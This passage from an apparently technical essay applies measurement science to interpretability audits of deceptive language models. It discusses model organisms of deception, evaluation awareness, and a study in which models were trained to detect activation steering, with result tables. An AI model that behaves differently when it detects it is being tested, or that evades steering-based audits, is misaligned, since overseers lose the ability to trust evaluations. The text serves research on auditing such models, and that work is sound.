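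The philosopher Anna Alexandrova considers construct validation sound in principle, but objects that psychologists who study well-being often avoid theory and rely on respondents' folk beliefs. A team that labels prompts "deceptive" by intuition and then reports correlations does much the same. Denny Borsboom sets a stricter condition: a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A high AUROC does not establish that the attribute exists or that it has this causal effect.

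Even so, a validity argument is the right tool for the steps between links, though a budget still works for the rates within them. To build the argument for T-12, analysts would name layout, length and style as nuisances before testing, edit each one separately, and report how much the score changes.

### Reference cases that behave differently

Deception has no reference standard comparable to a national kilogram, so teams use model organisms. A model organism may not be commutable, meaning that methods may respond to it differently than to real deception. The manufactured serums that medical laboratories calibrate against can have the same problem.

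IUPAC's *commutability of a reference material* (2021) defines the property by comparing two measurement procedures. If one procedure reads patient samples 10% higher than the other, it should also read the reference material 10% higher. A material that breaks this relation will spoil a calibration. Miller (2019), in *Understanding and Implementing Commutability*, follows a 15% error of this kind down a calibration chain:

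| Step | With a commutable material | With a 15% error |
|---|---|---|
| Reference material | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| Manufacturer's working calibrator | 81.4 | 93.6 |
| Calibrator supplied to laboratories | 83.8 | 96.4 |
| Patient's result | 64.3 | 73.9 |

Both chains could have complete records and an unbroken series of calibrations, but the second gives every patient the wrong result. Miller partly blames regulation for the use of such materials. A 1998 European directive required manufacturers to trace their calibrators to higher references but did not require those references to be suitable. A rule requiring every safety case to cite a successful test on a model organism could have the same effect.

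Model organisms may not be commutable. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 organisms based on seven models and reports that their training leaves readable traces in the activations. An auditing method could succeed by finding these traces, which a model that became deceptive in ordinary training might not have. *AuditBench* (2026) points out that organisms that freely confess when asked are poor stand-ins for models that conceal their behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding that interpretability results from organisms depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe, and proposes checking whether an organism's activations look natural.

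Laboratories test for commutability by measuring the reference material and a set of patient samples with two measurement procedures. They then compare the difference in bias between the material and the samples with a limit based on medical need. With a limit of 3%, a difference of 1% ± 1% passes, 6% ± 2% fails, and 3% ± 2% is inconclusive. JCTLM's *Commutability of certified reference materials* (2018) also recommends another method, which checks whether calibrating with the material makes the procedures agree on patient samples. Commutability depends on the procedure as well as the material. In one of Miller's examples, a material worked for six of seven measuring systems.

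A similar test for model organisms could compare two ways of making a model behave as if it were deployed, such as steering and adding a sentence to the prompt. In place of patient samples, the team would use ordinary models with harmless habits that change when the model is being tested, such as giving longer answers to benchmark questions. Suppose the added sentence closes 80% of the gap between test and deployment behavior for these natural habits, and steering closes 40%. If both methods close 80% of the gap on a model organism, the organism results would overstate steering's effect on natural habits by a factor of two.

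If that ratio were stable across organisms, the team could correct for it, as Miller describes for laboratories. The correction adds uncertainty, and someone has to recheck it when the materials or instruments change. Miller says laboratories don't currently do this rechecking. Deception poses a harder problem for the test because nobody has a collection of ordinary models known to be strategically deceptive, whereas medical laboratories have plenty of patient samples that contain the substance they measure.

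### A measured system that can react

A weight doesn't respond to being weighed. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, tested whether a language model can detect steering. They fine-tuned seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report whether a vector had been added to their activations and which concept it represented. They trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others.

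| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Named the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models raised a false alarm in the 125 trials without steering, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4%. Gemma reported a concept only 6% of the time when steered with random vectors of the same length.

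Detection depended on strength and direction. Fonseca Rivera and Africa model the signal-to-noise ratio as

SNR = α √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

where Σ is the covariance of the unsteered activations. A push stands out if activations normally vary little in that direction. In the earlier example with two numbers, whose variances were 1/16 and 4, a push of length 1 has a ratio of 4 along x and 0.5 along y. The probe's direction was almost entirely x, so steering with it would be about eight times as noticeable as steering along y, even though y is what drives the behaviour.

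Detecting steering did not help the trained models resist it. In all five models tested on factual questions, steering towards a wrong answer succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often after the training. This was partly because the original models often produced garbled text under strong steering, while the trained ones stayed fluent. The training also reduced Gemma's score on school mathematics from 83% to 13%, and raised the larger Qwen model's rate of complying with harmful requests, without any steering, from 1% to 23%.

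The experiment therefore shows that models can learn to detect steering, but not that models under audit do so. Untrained models rarely reported the vectors, and Fonseca Rivera and Africa note that earlier tests on Claude models also found low reliability. Their own models were trained only to report steering, and a model that had learned to act on it might behave differently. They warn that steering may be a reliable evaluation tool only for a limited time.

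Metrologists deal with instruments that disturb what they measure. A cold thermometer cools a small cup of tea, and someone who knows the heat capacities can correct for this or use a smaller thermometer. An auditor can similarly try weaker steering and check whether the effect shrinks smoothly. But a correction only works if the disturbance follows a stable law, and a model that interprets steering as a sign of a test could change its behaviour in either direction. This is more like a questionnaire whose purpose people guess, since they may then change their answers.

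Psychologists deal with this by giving the control group an equally suspicious task, and auditors can do the same. If a model detects both an "awareness" vector and a control vector, detection can't explain the difference between their effects. Random vectors are poor controls here, since Gemma detected 91% of meaningful vectors but few random ones. Vectors for unrelated concepts, like the bookshelf vectors in the GLM-5 replication, are better. The auditor can also ask the model whether anything has altered its activations, and compare its answers with and without steering. A denial is only weak evidence that the model detected nothing, because it may detect more than it reports.

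### Failures that are not small errors

The law of propagation assumes small errors, so that a slightly wrong input gives a slightly wrong result. Many interpretability failures don't follow this pattern. Gemma detected 0% of vectors at a strength of 0.5, 56% at 1, and 94% at 2. An analyst who measured the slope at low strengths would have predicted almost no detection at all three.

Many links are also simply right or wrong. Suppose a team steers against evaluation awareness and measures a misbehaviour rate of 8% ± 1%. It believes with a probability of 0.70 that the steering removed the model's recognition of a test. If it didn't, the team's best estimate comes from an earlier model, at 30% ± 3%. Combining the two cases gives a mean of

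0.70 × 8 + 0.30 × 30 = 14.6%

with a standard uncertainty of about 10 points. These figures are arithmetically correct but useless to a reader. The usual interval of two standard uncertainties runs from about −6% to 35%, and the true rate is almost certainly not near 14.6%, because that value is more than five standard uncertainties away from both estimates. The team should report the two cases separately: 8% ± 1% if the steering worked, with a probability of 0.70, and about 30% if it didn't.

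Metrologists don't use the propagation law for this kind of failure either. Müller-Schöll, who works for a balance manufacturer, stresses in *Metrological Traceability* (2025) that a result either is traceable or isn't. The uncertainty describes results from an intact chain, and laboratories rely on procedures, training and comparisons with other laboratories to catch mistakes. A note in JCGM's entry on measurement also excludes from measurement *nominal properties*, which sort things into kinds without size or order. Whether a direction represents recognition of a test is a question about a nominal property.

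The reply is good, but it depends on how often mistakes occur. A laboratory can leave mistakes out of its uncertainty budget because it has good reason to think they are rare. Interpretability teams lack that reason because directions often fail the tests described so far. They need to report both the uncertainty and the chance of failure, which will often matter more.

### Which rules survive

Interpretability has an advantage over metrology because a stored model snapshot doesn't wear out. Measuring instruments age and wear between calibrations, so a certificate describes an instrument only at the moment of calibration. Müller-Schöll compares traceability to passing a baton in a relay race for this reason. If a model's weights, software and inputs stay the same, a result from March still holds in December, so a team needs to test again only when one of them changes.

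| Metrology's rule | Standing | Use in interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Record the method, conditions and result of every link | Unchanged | As in the record for T-12 |
| A missing link breaks the chain | Unchanged | Strong evidence at one end doesn't repair it |
| State exactly what the measurement is of | Unchanged | Give the definition used, and the results under rival definitions if they differ |
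| Trace each result to a reference standard | Altered | Trace it to a documented procedure and narrow the claim to match |
| Check that reference materials are commutable | Altered | Compare model organisms with natural, harmless habits until better cases exist |
| Correct for the instrument's effect on the object | Altered | Use controls that the model is equally likely to notice |
| Recalibrate at fixed intervals | Altered | Test again after a change to the model, software or inputs |
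| Combine the uncertainties of all links into one figure | Dropped | Keep a budget for each rate; use probabilities and a validity argument between links |
| Use a calibrated instrument on any object within its range | Dropped | Validate the direction again in each new model |
| Leave mistakes out of the stated uncertainty | Dropped | State the probability that each link fails |
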